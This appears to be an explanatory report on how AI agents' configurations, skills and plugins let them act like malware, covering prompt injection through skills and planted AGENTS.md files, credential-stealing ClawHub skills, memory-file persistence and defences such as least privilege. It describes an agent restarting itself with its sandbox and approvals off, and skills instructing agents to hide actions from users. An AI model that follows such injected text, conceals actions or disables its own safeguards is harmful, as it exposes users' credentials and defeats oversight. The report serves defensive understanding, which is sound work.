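# When an AI agent's configuration or plugins make it behave like malware

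## Agents, skills and what counts as malware

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions on a computer. It can run commands, edit files and send messages, and for many jobs it also holds its owner's credentials (the passwords, keys and session files that prove identity to other services). Malware, roughly software that someone builds to do harm, needs much the same access. An agent that copies a password file to a remote server may be making a backup its owner asked for, following a stranger's hidden instruction, or making a mistake, and the copying looks the same in each case. An agent can behave like malware because of its configuration (the settings and instruction files that fix what it may do), an add-on, or a mistake.

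### How an agent turns a request into actions

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools for tasks such as reading a file or running a command. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness executes it, and the result goes into the context window, which is all the text the model can see when it chooses its next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action, verifying the result and repeating until the task is done. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a programmer asks for a fix to some failing tests. Without being told the steps, the agent may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again.

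Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and Codex is OpenAI's. Anthropic says Claude Code can use "any command you could run" from the terminal, the window in which a user types commands to the operating system. At the start of each session, it loads a memory file, CLAUDE.md, with the user's standing instructions. A permission mode sets how often the agent must stop and ask for approval. In manual mode, it asks before every file edit and command. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a separate classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can reverse a bad edit, but it can't undo actions on remote systems, such as a change to a company database.

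OpenClaw is a more general assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. He soon renamed it Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. After Anthropic's lawyers complained, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. When Steinberger announced the OpenClaw name, he said the project had more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project. The project released version 2.0 in August.

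The program runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Steinberger rightly presented this as an advantage, since keys and data stay with their owner. But *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, notes that the same design lets a compromised OpenClaw damage essentially the whole system, unless the user has set it up to run in a sandbox, a confined environment with no access to the rest of the machine.

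### Skills, plugins, MCP servers and registries

An agent doesn't start out knowing a particular company's procedures or a particular service's quirks, and developers have tried several ways of teaching it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive approaches. The first, ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024, let the model call a fixed list of operations on the provider's own server. No outside code ran on the user's machine, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. Few developers adopted the system.

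The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, followed in November 2024. Connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate pieces of software, but with a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one. An MCP server is a separate program that uses this protocol to offer an agent tools, each with a name and defined parameters. Users can install a server that nobody has reviewed.

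Anthropic introduced the third mechanism, Agent Skills, in October 2025. It published the format as an open standard that December, and several dozen products have since adopted it, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. A skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md. This file has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by a body of instructions to the agent in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold reference documents, templates and scripts, which are small programs for the agent to run. Because the instructions are in prose, people who cannot program can write a skill.

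The agent does not read all this at once. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) sets out the order, with a skill for handling PDF documents as the example:

1. At startup the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of any request.
2. When a request seems to match a description, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md and reads the body in full. A user who mentions a PDF form would set this off.
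3. The agent opens further files only if the body refers to them and the task calls for them. The PDF skill keeps its advice on filling in forms in a separate file for this reason.

The agent can, however, run a skill's scripts without loading their text into the context window. The PDF skill, for example, includes a script that extracts the fields of a form. Anthropic's rationale is that ordinary code handles such tasks more efficiently than a language model and gives the same answer every time. Li and colleagues point out that this weakens security, because the agent receives the script's output without having seen the code that produced it.

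They also find that no mechanism checks whether a skill's body keeps to the purpose described in its header, although users rely on that description when installing the skill and agents rely on it when selecting the skill. An author may also list the tools a skill is allowed to use, but the standard doesn't require harnesses to enforce the list. Claude Code takes the list into account, while Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents ignores it.

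"Plugin" has a broader meaning now than it did in 2023. Anthropic defines a Claude Code plugin as a directory of components that the program installs and loads as one unit, and its *Customize Claude Code with plugins* lists MCP servers and hooks among the possible components. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work, so a plugin, unlike a skill alone, can run code without the model initiating it. OpenClaw plugins can also include skills.

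Users find skills through registries, which are public sites that list or host them. OpenClaw's own registry is ClawHub, but the agent can also install skills from the registry skills.sh or directly from a code repository, according to OpenClaw's *Skills*. ClawHub now shows the results of security scans on each skill's page. Other registries do much less. In January 2026, three months after the skill format appeared, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) from two sites that did not vet them. Both sites mainly index whatever skills their software finds in public repositories.

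### What malware means

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists about a dozen definitions of "malware" in its online glossary, most of them from its own publications. NIST warns readers not to take any entry as the official or preferred one, so it matters which document a definition comes from. Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, defines malicious code as "software or firmware intended to perform an unauthorized process" that will harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, which means the process will expose data, corrupt it or stop the system working.

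The definition has three elements: an intention, a lack of authorization and a harm. The first two are hard to apply to agents. A user who installs a skill has authorized something, though perhaps not what the skill then does, and when an agent deletes the wrong folder, no author intended the deletion. The word "software" also fits a page of prose instructions poorly. Another wording on the list, from Special Publication 800-83, covers only a program that someone covertly inserts into another program. A strict reading would exclude a harmful skill that the user installed openly. Researchers and security companies have since written definitions specifically for skills, but these definitions differ.

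Several narrower terms recur in the reports on agents. A trojan is malware presented as useful software, so that the victim installs it willingly. NIST (2005) listed Trojan horses as a main category of malware, alongside viruses and worms. An infostealer collects credentials and other private data and sends them to its operator. A backdoor is a concealed way into a machine that bypasses the normal login, and NIST classed it as an attacker's tool. One piece of malware can fit more than one of these terms. VirusTotal described a ClawHub skill that offered financial data and told users to install an extra program first. On a Mac, that program was a trojan infostealer. The skill itself contained almost no code, and VirusTotal described the workflow as the malware. No antivirus engine flagged the skill.

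A potentially unwanted application is software that security products flag as objectionable although it does not meet their definition of malware. Adware is the familiar example. Publication 800-53 counts only "some forms of adware" as malicious code, so the rest belongs either to this lesser category or to neither.

### The confused deputy

None of these terms quite describes a trustworthy program that does an attacker's work, which computer security calls a "confused deputy". The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The engineers wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so they gave it permission to write to files in its own directory, which held both the statistics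 file and the company's billing records.

The compiler also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

Hardy did not blame the compiler's code, which was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. Teaching the compiler to refuse the billing file by name would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more later. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted on others' behalf with authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that licensed it, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a reference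 that both identifies a file and confers the right to write to it. A customer with no capability for the billing file would have had none to pass to the compiler.

Language models have the same problem, and it is harder to fix in them. The usual attack is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if its user had written it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. A database engine can keep commands and data apart because it handles them differently, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's. David C argues that a classical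 confused deputy can be repaired, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", and designers can only make attacks rarer and limit their effects.

David C recommends a rule, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the rights the user would give that stranger. The rule is attractive for email but very awkward for skills, because people install a skill so that the agent will follow a stranger's instructions with the user's own rights.

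Li and colleagues define the gap between what a skill declares and what its approval allows. Let A be the set of all actions open to the agent, and D the smaller set that the skill declares in its description and header. A user who approves the skill has in mind D, plus anything they have read in the skill's body, but the approval grants all of A. The gap is A \ D, the actions the agent can take that the skill does not declare. For a PDF skill, D might be reading documents and writing out their text, while A \ D could include opening the file that holds the user's keys and sending it away. The approval also covers every later session, and because it attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a fixed version of its text, it extends to any changes the author makes afterwards.

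The size of A depends on the installation. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers but with the user's full rights under Claude Code, which has since added optional file and network isolation. Users can also misunderstand what a setting limits. OpenClaw lets users restrict which skills an agent sees, but warns that this does not restrict the commands the agent can run.

When a skill does run with full rights, its scripts and its prose instructions do harm in different ways. A malicious script is an ordinary trojan, which Hardy mentioned in passing as the "companion problem" to the confused deputy. Whoever runs a program gives it their authority, and the program may abuse it. The prose instructions are a case of the confused deputy. Their author has no access to the user's machine, but the agent has plenty, all of it legitimate. The agent uses the user's authority for the author's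 purposes because it cannot reliably tell whose purposes they are. At Tymshare, the customer tricked the company's program into harming the company, whereas here the harm falls on the person who installed the skill.

### Three routes to harm

The first route is through settings that give an agent more access and autonomy than its work requires. For example, someone might connect it to a mailbox and a password store, let it act without asking, and leave the sandbox off. These settings may cause no harm by themselves, but they determine the size of A, and therefore the most harm that a later mistake or injected instruction can do.

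A second route is a component written to do harm. Anthropic warned of malicious skills in the post that launched the format, and advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others. Within months, attackers were exploiting ClawHub, most visibly in the ClawHavoc campaign.

The last is error with no malicious author. Many of the skills that VirusTotal flagged in February 2026 were merely careless, with passwords written into the code or far more permissions than they needed. An agent can also do damage without any add-on by misreading what its user wanted. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from their count of malicious skills by requiring signs of intentional abuse. The wording of Publication 800-53 suggests the same distinction, since a careless author doesn't intend an unauthorized process. A leaked password does the same harm to its owner either way, but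 intent affects the remedy, because a registry can ban a malicious author, whereas a careless one mostly needs to be told about the bug.

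## How configuration gives an agent the reach of malware

Most of the settings that widen an agent's reach exist for convenience. If an assistant can open every file, its owner never has to find one for it, and with a saved password it can send an email instead of only drafting it. Together, these settings can give an agent most of the capabilities of a remote-access trojan. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026) describes OpenClaw as a program with limited built-in security controls that takes in untrusted text, downloads and runs outside code, and acts with whatever credentials its owner has assigned it. Eight settings account for most of this reach.

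| Setting | What it allows | Malware function it resembles | Usual limit | Cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | Reading and changing any file the user can | Searching a disk for valuable data, or destroying it | Access to one project folder | The user has to copy in anything else the job needs |
| Command execution | Running any program with the user's rights | Running an attacker's code | A list of approved commands, or a sandbox | Work stops at an unlisted tool, and a sandbox needs new settings for each new capability |
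| Approval prompts off | Acting without asking | Working unnoticed | Prompts, or a classifier that reviews actions | Interruptions, or some wrongly blocked actions |
| Stored credentials | Logging in to mail, code hosts and cloud services | Credential theft | Separate accounts and short-lived tokens | Someone has to create and renew them |
| Network access | Fetching pages and sending data anywhere | Exfiltration, and downloading more malware | A list of permitted destinations | Web research and software installation fail at unlisted sites |
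| Control through chat apps | Taking orders from the owner's phone | A backdoor's remote control | Pairing codes and approved groups | Each new person or group needs approval |
| Scheduled running | Starting work with nobody present | Regular check-ins with an operator | No schedule, or a few fixed jobs | No overnight work or reminders |
| Memory files | Carrying instructions into later sessions | Persistence, or survival after a restart or clean-up | Read-only files, with a person reviewing changes | The agent can't record what it learns on its own |

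A backup program also reads every file and sends data away on a schedule, so a resemblance in function doesn't make a program malicious.

A careless choice in one setting can also undo a careful choice in another. According to langcraft-flux's *Security & Permissions*, a third-party guide to OpenClaw, the owner decides whether the agent may run no commands, only approved ones or any; whether it asks for approval always, only for unlisted commands or never; and whether commands run in a sandbox, on the machine that hosts OpenClaw or on another paired device. In its February 2026 documentation, OpenClaw warned of installations that directed commands to the sandbox while the sandbox was off, so the commands ran directly on the host. OpenClaw has an audit command that looks for such mismatches.

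Control through chat is the setting closest to a backdoor, since anyone whose message the agent accepts can use the owner's rights. In OpenClaw, a process called the gateway receives the messages. By default it accepts connections only from the same machine, as OpenClaw's *Security* explains, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message. However, the ready-made container images (packaged copies of the program) accept outside connections, and a few workplace channels accept messages from every member of the workspace. The design assumes a single trusted operator, so OpenClaw recommends that people who don't trust one another use separate gateways and credentials, ideally under separate user accounts or on separate machines.

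None of these limits holds if the agent can change its own settings. OpenClaw's developers kept a list of settings that the model could not change, but the program gained settings that the list did not cover. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, reports that after a prompt injection, a model with access to the owner's gateway tool could save changes to how commands ran and where the program forwarded credentials.

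### Approval prompts and their replacements

The most detailed figures on any of these limits concern approval prompts. They come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results because it offers auto mode as a replacement for the prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove much, since most prompts concern safe commands.

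Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they had less to lose in a test environment than on their own machines, but these conditions don't explain away such a large gap.

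A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off, and 62% of users have at some point either turned them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Others approve a programming-language interpreter in advance, which in practice permits any command.

There is also direct evidence that the permission setting changes how often an attack succeeds. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. In Codex's auto-review mode, where a reviewer checks actions before they run, 5.83% succeeded against the same model. Anthropic's role and OpenAI's later update to the reviewer make the figures a poor basis for ranking the companies, but they matter less when comparing two modes of one product.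 The Claude models in the test had no failures in auto mode and almost none with every safeguard off (0.09% on average), so their resistance came mostly from the models themselves.

Auto mode also makes errors. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

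### Keys in readable files

An agent that works unattended has to log in unattended, and the simplest way to allow this is to store its credentials in a text file it can open. On an ordinary computer, file permissions mostly separate one user from another and do much less to separate programs run by the same user, so malware running under the agent's account can usually open whatever the agent can. If the file has the same name and location on every installation, the malware doesn't need to search for it. OpenClaw publishes a list of where it stores the credentials for each service to help owners audit access or plan backups, and malware authors can read it too.

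Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, documented such a theft in February 2026. Malware on one victim's computer copied OpenClaw's main settings file, which contained an email address and the token for connecting to the gateway. It also took the private key that identifies the victim's device to OpenClaw, and the agent's personality and memory files. Hudson Rock inferred from the agent's instructions that the memory files probably held daily logs, private messages and calendar entries.

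The agent had done nothing wrong, and the malware had no component written for OpenClaw; it collected files by extension and folder name. According to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, thought it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer in use since 2018. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* took the case as a sign that criminals were hunting for agents' secrets. That goes further than Hudson Rock's finding that the malware captured the agent's files by chance, although Hudson Rock expects malware authors to write dedicated modules, as they have for Chrome and Telegram.

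The value of the stolen files depends partly on other settings. An attacker can use the gateway token from outside only if the gateway accepts outside connections, which it doesn't by default. A key for a paid service, however, works from anywhere until someone cancels it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived tokens, each good for one task, which a separate program issues when the agent needs them. A stolen token then soon expires, but the owner has to run another program, and a job that outlasts its token stops halfway.

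### Settings that arrive with other people's work

The owner chose the settings described so far. Coding agents also load settings from a file in the project folder, so that everyone on a team gets the same set-up when they copy the project. Anyone who can contribute to the project can change that file. Reviewers tend to treat it as background information, although it can start programs.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point, describe three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. Anthropic had fixed all three before the article appeared on 25 February 2026.

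- **Hooks.** Claude Code asked users whether they trusted a new folder, in words suggesting that it would seek permission before running anything. Once the user agreed, hooks in the project's settings ran with no further question. Check Point reported this on 21 July 2025, and Anthropic completed its fix, a clearer warning, on 26 August.
- **MCP servers.** A project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers, whose start-up commands then ran before the user had answered the trust question. Check Point reported the flaw on 3 September. Since the fix of 22 September, no server starts without the user's approval.
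- **Redirected traffic.** A project could send Claude Code's requests to a server of its author's choosing. The program made its first requests, which included the user's API key (the credential for Anthropic's paid service), before the user had answered. Check Point reported this on 28 October, and since 28 December Claude Code has made no requests until the user trusts the folder.

ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* lists severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the hook and MCP flaws and 5.3 for the redirect. The lower score is a little misleading, because the hook and MCP flaws compromised one programmer's machine, whereas Donenfeld and Vanunu found that an attacker could use a key stolen through the redirect to read and delete a whole team's files.

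All three fixes apply at the moment of consent, so they do little for a user who has already trusted a folder. An attack that surfaced in October 2026 depended on such trust. It used AGENTS.md, a plain text file of project instructions that Codex and several other agents read at the start of a session. Since September, Claude Code has also read it in folders that have no CLAUDE.md.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October) reports that the company's software stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The file looked like routine engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there. Forever Security's researchers point out that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click. Operating systems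 ask the user before running a downloaded program, but they don't do this for text files.

The researchers demonstrated this route but don't know whether an attacker used it on their customer. Security engineer Marc David (2026) adds in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the route depends on the browser, because Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without asking by default, while Brave asked first when journalists tried it.

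In the company's tests, Codex followed the planted file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the package. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, notes that Codex follows the file only in a trusted folder, and that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Codex also changed computer-wide settings, so every later session would run the attacker's command in any project.

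For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own file, with instructions for a change that would redirect the program's traffic, including the user's login token. This worked about half the time. The two tests used different files and aimed at different results, so the 90% and 50% rates aren't a fair comparison of the products. Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, and nobody else has checked its numbers.

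It is harder to say which limits helped. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, reports that Claude Code's approval prompt stopped the attack in half the cases. But Markovic reports that Claude Code also often refuses such changes by itself, so the prompt may be only part of the reason. Codex's sandbox blocked the download, but then failed because Codex was able to start a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approvals off. Marc David attributes this step to the planted file, while Cornelißen quotes Forever Security as saying that the model itself wrote the switch that turned them off.

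Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows an AGENTS.md file is working as designed. That seems right about reading the file, but it is less convincing about an agent's power to rewrite its own settings or restart itself without a sandbox, which a vendor could restrict. Users have an easy remedy, which is to start agents only in a project folder they know or in an empty one. About half of Forever Security's customers had someone running a coding agent in Downloads.

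### Instructions that outlast the skill

The change to Codex's settings would have survived the deletion of the file that caused it. Ordinary prose in a memory file can persist in the same way. A skill's installer, or the agent acting on the skill's instructions, can add a line to the memory file, and the line may have no label showing where it came from. Because the memory file is stored outside the skill's folder, the line stays when the owner deletes the skill. At the next start, the model reads it alongside the owner's own preferences and gives it the same weight.

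VirusTotal found a skill on ClawHub whose installer openly added reminders to two of the files that OpenClaw loads at every start. The skill's author presented it as the first AI religion and as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. VirusTotal was concerned about the method, because a few lines added the same way could have permanently weakened the agent's safeguards. Another skill, perhaps an art project, used the scheduler to make the agent contact a website every four hours for new instructions, much as malware checks in with its operator.

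Such persistence is hard to find. An ordinary trojan survives a restart by adding an entry to the system's registry or installing a background service, and security software checks those places. A line in a memory file involves no running process, and it may read like something the owner wrote. Removing the bad skill isn't enough, so ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* calls manual inspection of memory files a critical part of responding to any incident that involves an agent.

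Conventional malware has used agents' settings for the same purpose. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that worms of the Shai-Hulud family, which spread through software packages, have added hooks to Claude Code's settings. The hooks run the worm's code whenever a session starts, even after the user has uninstalled the infected package.

VirusTotal recommends protecting memory files as carefully as login keys, by making them read-only, watching for changes and reviewing each change like code. But the agent then stops learning its owner's habits unless the owner approves every note, and an owner who clicks through 97% of command prompts may not read the notes any more closely.

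### One request under two configurations

In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programmer who makes a harmless request, asking an agent to rename a shopping-cart program's calculateTotal function to calculate_total without changing what it does. But someone has added a line to the project's instruction file directing the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first.

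To upload the archive, the agent needs permission to read it, run a file-transfer program and connect to the server. If the agent has all three permissions, it can upload the archive and rename the function, and the finished code passes every test, so a programmer who checks only the code sees nothing wrong. If the configuration blocks the connection, the agent still reads the bad instruction and may try to obey it, but the upload fails and the agent can still rename the function.

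The difference is larger between whole configurations. Suppose that in the broad configuration, the agent runs with the programmer's full rights, saved credentials and an open network, and never asks for approval. In the narrow one, it can edit the project folder and run the project's tests, but it has no credentials and no network access except the harness's link to the model. The bad instruction could now be anything.

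| What the instruction could reach | Broad configuration | Narrow configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the project | Read, change or delete them | The same |
| Keys and documents elsewhere on the machine | Read and copy them | No access |
| Outside servers | Send them anything the agent can read | No connection |
| Mail, code-hosting and cloud accounts | Act as the programmer | No credentials to use |
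| The agent's settings and memory files | Change them all, and so affect later sessions | Change only those kept in the project folder |

The narrow configuration still leaves some risk. The agent could damage the code or add a flaw that a colleague later runs, and it could add a line to the project's own instruction file unless that file is read-only. But the programmer was going to review the changes anyway, and version control can reverse them. The restriction doesn't hinder the renaming, but it would get in the way if the programmer next asked the agent to update a library, because the agent can't download one.

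Shi and colleagues turn this comparison into a test. Let C be the full configuration and C⁻ᵖ the same configuration without permission p. The agent does the task once under each, from the same starting point, and produces results Y and Y⁻ᵖ. The permission is unnecessary for the task if

Pass(Y) and Pass(Y⁻ᵖ) and A(C⁻ᵖ) ⊊ A(C),

where Pass means that the result passes the functional tests, and A(C) is the set of actions that C allows. The last condition requires that removing p really takes something away. If the agent may read a whole folder, withdrawing its permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing, and a successful run would prove nothing. People who narrow a configuration by hand can make the same mistake.

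The method flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in a published collection and 3 of 85 benign ones. Testing a file took 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents on average. Every run used the same renaming task, which needs very little access, and the method might separate malicious from benign files less clearly on tasks that need the network. Shi and colleagues caution that a flag means only that a file calls for more access than the task requires, which may also be true of an honest author's optional steps. A user also can't safely remove every permission that the test marks as unnecessary, because the test may mark each of two editing tools as unnecessary when the agent needs at least one of them.

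### Least privilege and separate accounts

The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a program should have only the access its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the rule to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. According to the paper, organisations settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a set of permissions each time. Withholding all other credentials prevents the agent from misusing them, however capable it is or however persuasive an attacker is.

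Withholding credentials is a more reliable limit than prompts or classifiers, which depend on a judgement made at the moment of action. The difficulty is deciding which credentials a task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that a request may be ambiguous, and a manipulated one may ask for more than the user intended. The paper also notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and proposes counting wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

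Agents left to choose their own tools often pick ones with more privileges than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of them picked a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged tool would have been enough. People also tend to grant more access than is needed. The same paper cites one security vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of the permissions they held.

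Phones offer a possible model, since each app declares the permissions it requests and the user grants or refuses them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that skills could declare permissions in the same way, but finds that current agents have only limited privilege management. It also warns that phone permissions have known problems, and that permissions for agents would have to be specific and understandable. Anthropic's figures on approval prompts give little reason to expect users to read vague permission requests.

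Keeping the agent isolated from anything valuable avoids many of these decisions. The security company Sophos considers OpenClaw safe only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data (*The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*). Microsoft's researchers advise against running it on an ordinary personal or work computer, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is unsuited to run on standard personal or enterprise*. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, is more permissive and sets out precautions, such as least-privilege access, for people who want to experiment.

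Sophos's advice is the safest but limits the agent the most, because an assistant in an empty sandbox can't answer its owner's mail. A compromise is to give the agent its own mailbox and its own user account on the computer, with the owner forwarding or sharing whatever a job requires. This takes time to set up and makes some jobs clumsy, since replies come from the agent's address. An agent following a bad instruction can still reach everything the owner has shared, but not the rest of the owner's mail. If something goes wrong, the owner can close the agent's accounts without replacing all their own passwords.

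## How a malicious skill steals credentials through an agent

A skill that steals credentials often also does its advertised job. One of the ClawHub skills that VirusTotal examined in February 2026 was a weather tool. It fetched forecasts from a real weather service, but it also took the file where OpenClaw users typically keep their keys and tokens and sent it to an outside address. Because the forecasts were real, users had no reason to suspect the skill.

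### From installation to theft

Installing a malicious skill may do no harm at first. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that agent software doesn't run a skill's installer automatically, but the model reads the instruction file every time it uses the skill. The attack therefore tends to start when the user asks for something that matches the skill's description.

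The skill's author next has to get a harmful step past the agent, and past the user too if the agent asks for approval. The usual way is to make the step look like part of the task. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives typical disguises, in which reading credentials is described as setting up a login, collecting files as synchronising context, and running a command as starting a helper. These labels are convincing because legitimate skills take the same steps. For example, a skill that posts to a company's chat system has to read a token first.

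Credentials are easy to read because they are usually stored in plain files or in environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to each program). The data then leaves over an ordinary connection, such as a web request or an email. Liu and colleagues describe a workflow skill that searched the folders where login keys are kept, collected credentials from environment variables and sent them to a server that the skill's author had labelled an analytics service.

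Finally, the attacker has to hide the theft from the user. A script can do this just by printing the result the user expects. An agent normally reports what it has done, so the attacker has to write instructions telling it not to. One email skill in Liu and colleagues' collection instructed the agent to add an outsider as a hidden recipient of the user's messages, without asking the user's permission or mentioning it.

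The theft fails if any of these steps fails. The agent may refuse a step, or its configuration may block access to the credentials or the network. Which defence can work depends on what carries out the theft.

### Scripts, fetched software and plain instructions

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a set of tests for OpenClaw and similar agents, sorts malicious skills by where the harm enters: written instructions that the agent follows, a helper script that comes with the skill, or the code of a bundled plugin, which bypasses the model. Attackers on ClawHub have also relied heavily on software that is not in the skill.

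**Bundled scripts.** The weather tool used a bundled script. So did a skill for checking the odds on prediction markets, which VirusTotal found to contain more than 460 lines of working, well-organised code. The script also gave an attacker a live command line on the user's machine as soon as the agent loaded it, even if the agent loaded it only to read the help text. In such cases the model doesn't decide whether the theft happens and may never see the code, so its good judgement offers little protection. A sandbox or a blocked network connection helps much more. A reviewer or scanner can also examine scripts before installation, although fewer than half of the skills on ClawHub contain any executable code (44.3% in March 2026, by Li, Guo and colleagues' count).

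An attacker can keep the malware on another site and include in the skill only a notice that the user or agent must first install an extra program. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that such false prerequisites were common in the early campaigns on ClawHub.

The security company Trend Micro found 39 skills, many of them overlapping with the ClawHavoc campaign, whose instructions required a supposed OpenClaw tool. The agent visited the tool's web page, read the installation instructions and, if the model followed them, installed Atomic Stealer, an infostealer for Macs that criminals can rent. The malware showed a fake dialogue box asking for the user's password, then requested control of Finder, the Mac's file manager, a permission that OpenClaw users may already have granted. It collected documents, the passwords in Apple's keychain and the saved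 data of 19 browsers, and uploaded them in an archive.

Trend Micro observed that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped, whereas GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept pressing the user to install it. Both models are now old, and Trend Micro gives no success rates. The user also had several chances to stop the attack, since macOS's security check rejected the program and the malware still needed the password.

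Once Atomic Stealer was running, it no longer needed the agent. It didn't even collect the files where OpenClaw users tend to keep their keys for AI services, and Trend Micro couldn't establish why. The malware had earlier reached Macs inside pirated software, and in this campaign the agent was mainly a new way to deliver it.

In the email case, the attack is a plain-language instruction, not a program. The agent already has a mail tool and permission to use it, and the skill author's sentence only changes who gets a copy. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that the operating system never executes the harmful part, because the agent carries it out by following instructions. A virus scanner looking for a malicious program would find none. Another skill, for the chat service Slack, barred the agent from using its tool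 for asking the user questions, which removed the easiest way for the user to notice anything.

Many defences against prompt injection separate trusted commands from outside data. Etteib and colleagues point out that this fails inside a skill, where a harmful sentence has the same authority as the many legitimate ones around it.

Attackers also combine these methods. Snyk (2026), a security company, scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed that 76 were malicious. All 76 contained malicious code patterns, and 91% also contained prompt injection. In the attack Snyk describes, the skill's written instructions first lead the agent to ignore security warnings, and a set-up script then steals the credentials.

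### What Liu and colleagues found in 98,380 skills

The individual cases show that these attacks exist, but not how malicious skills are typically built. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published the first large attempt to find out. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries, 25,187 from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com, and narrowed them down in three rounds.

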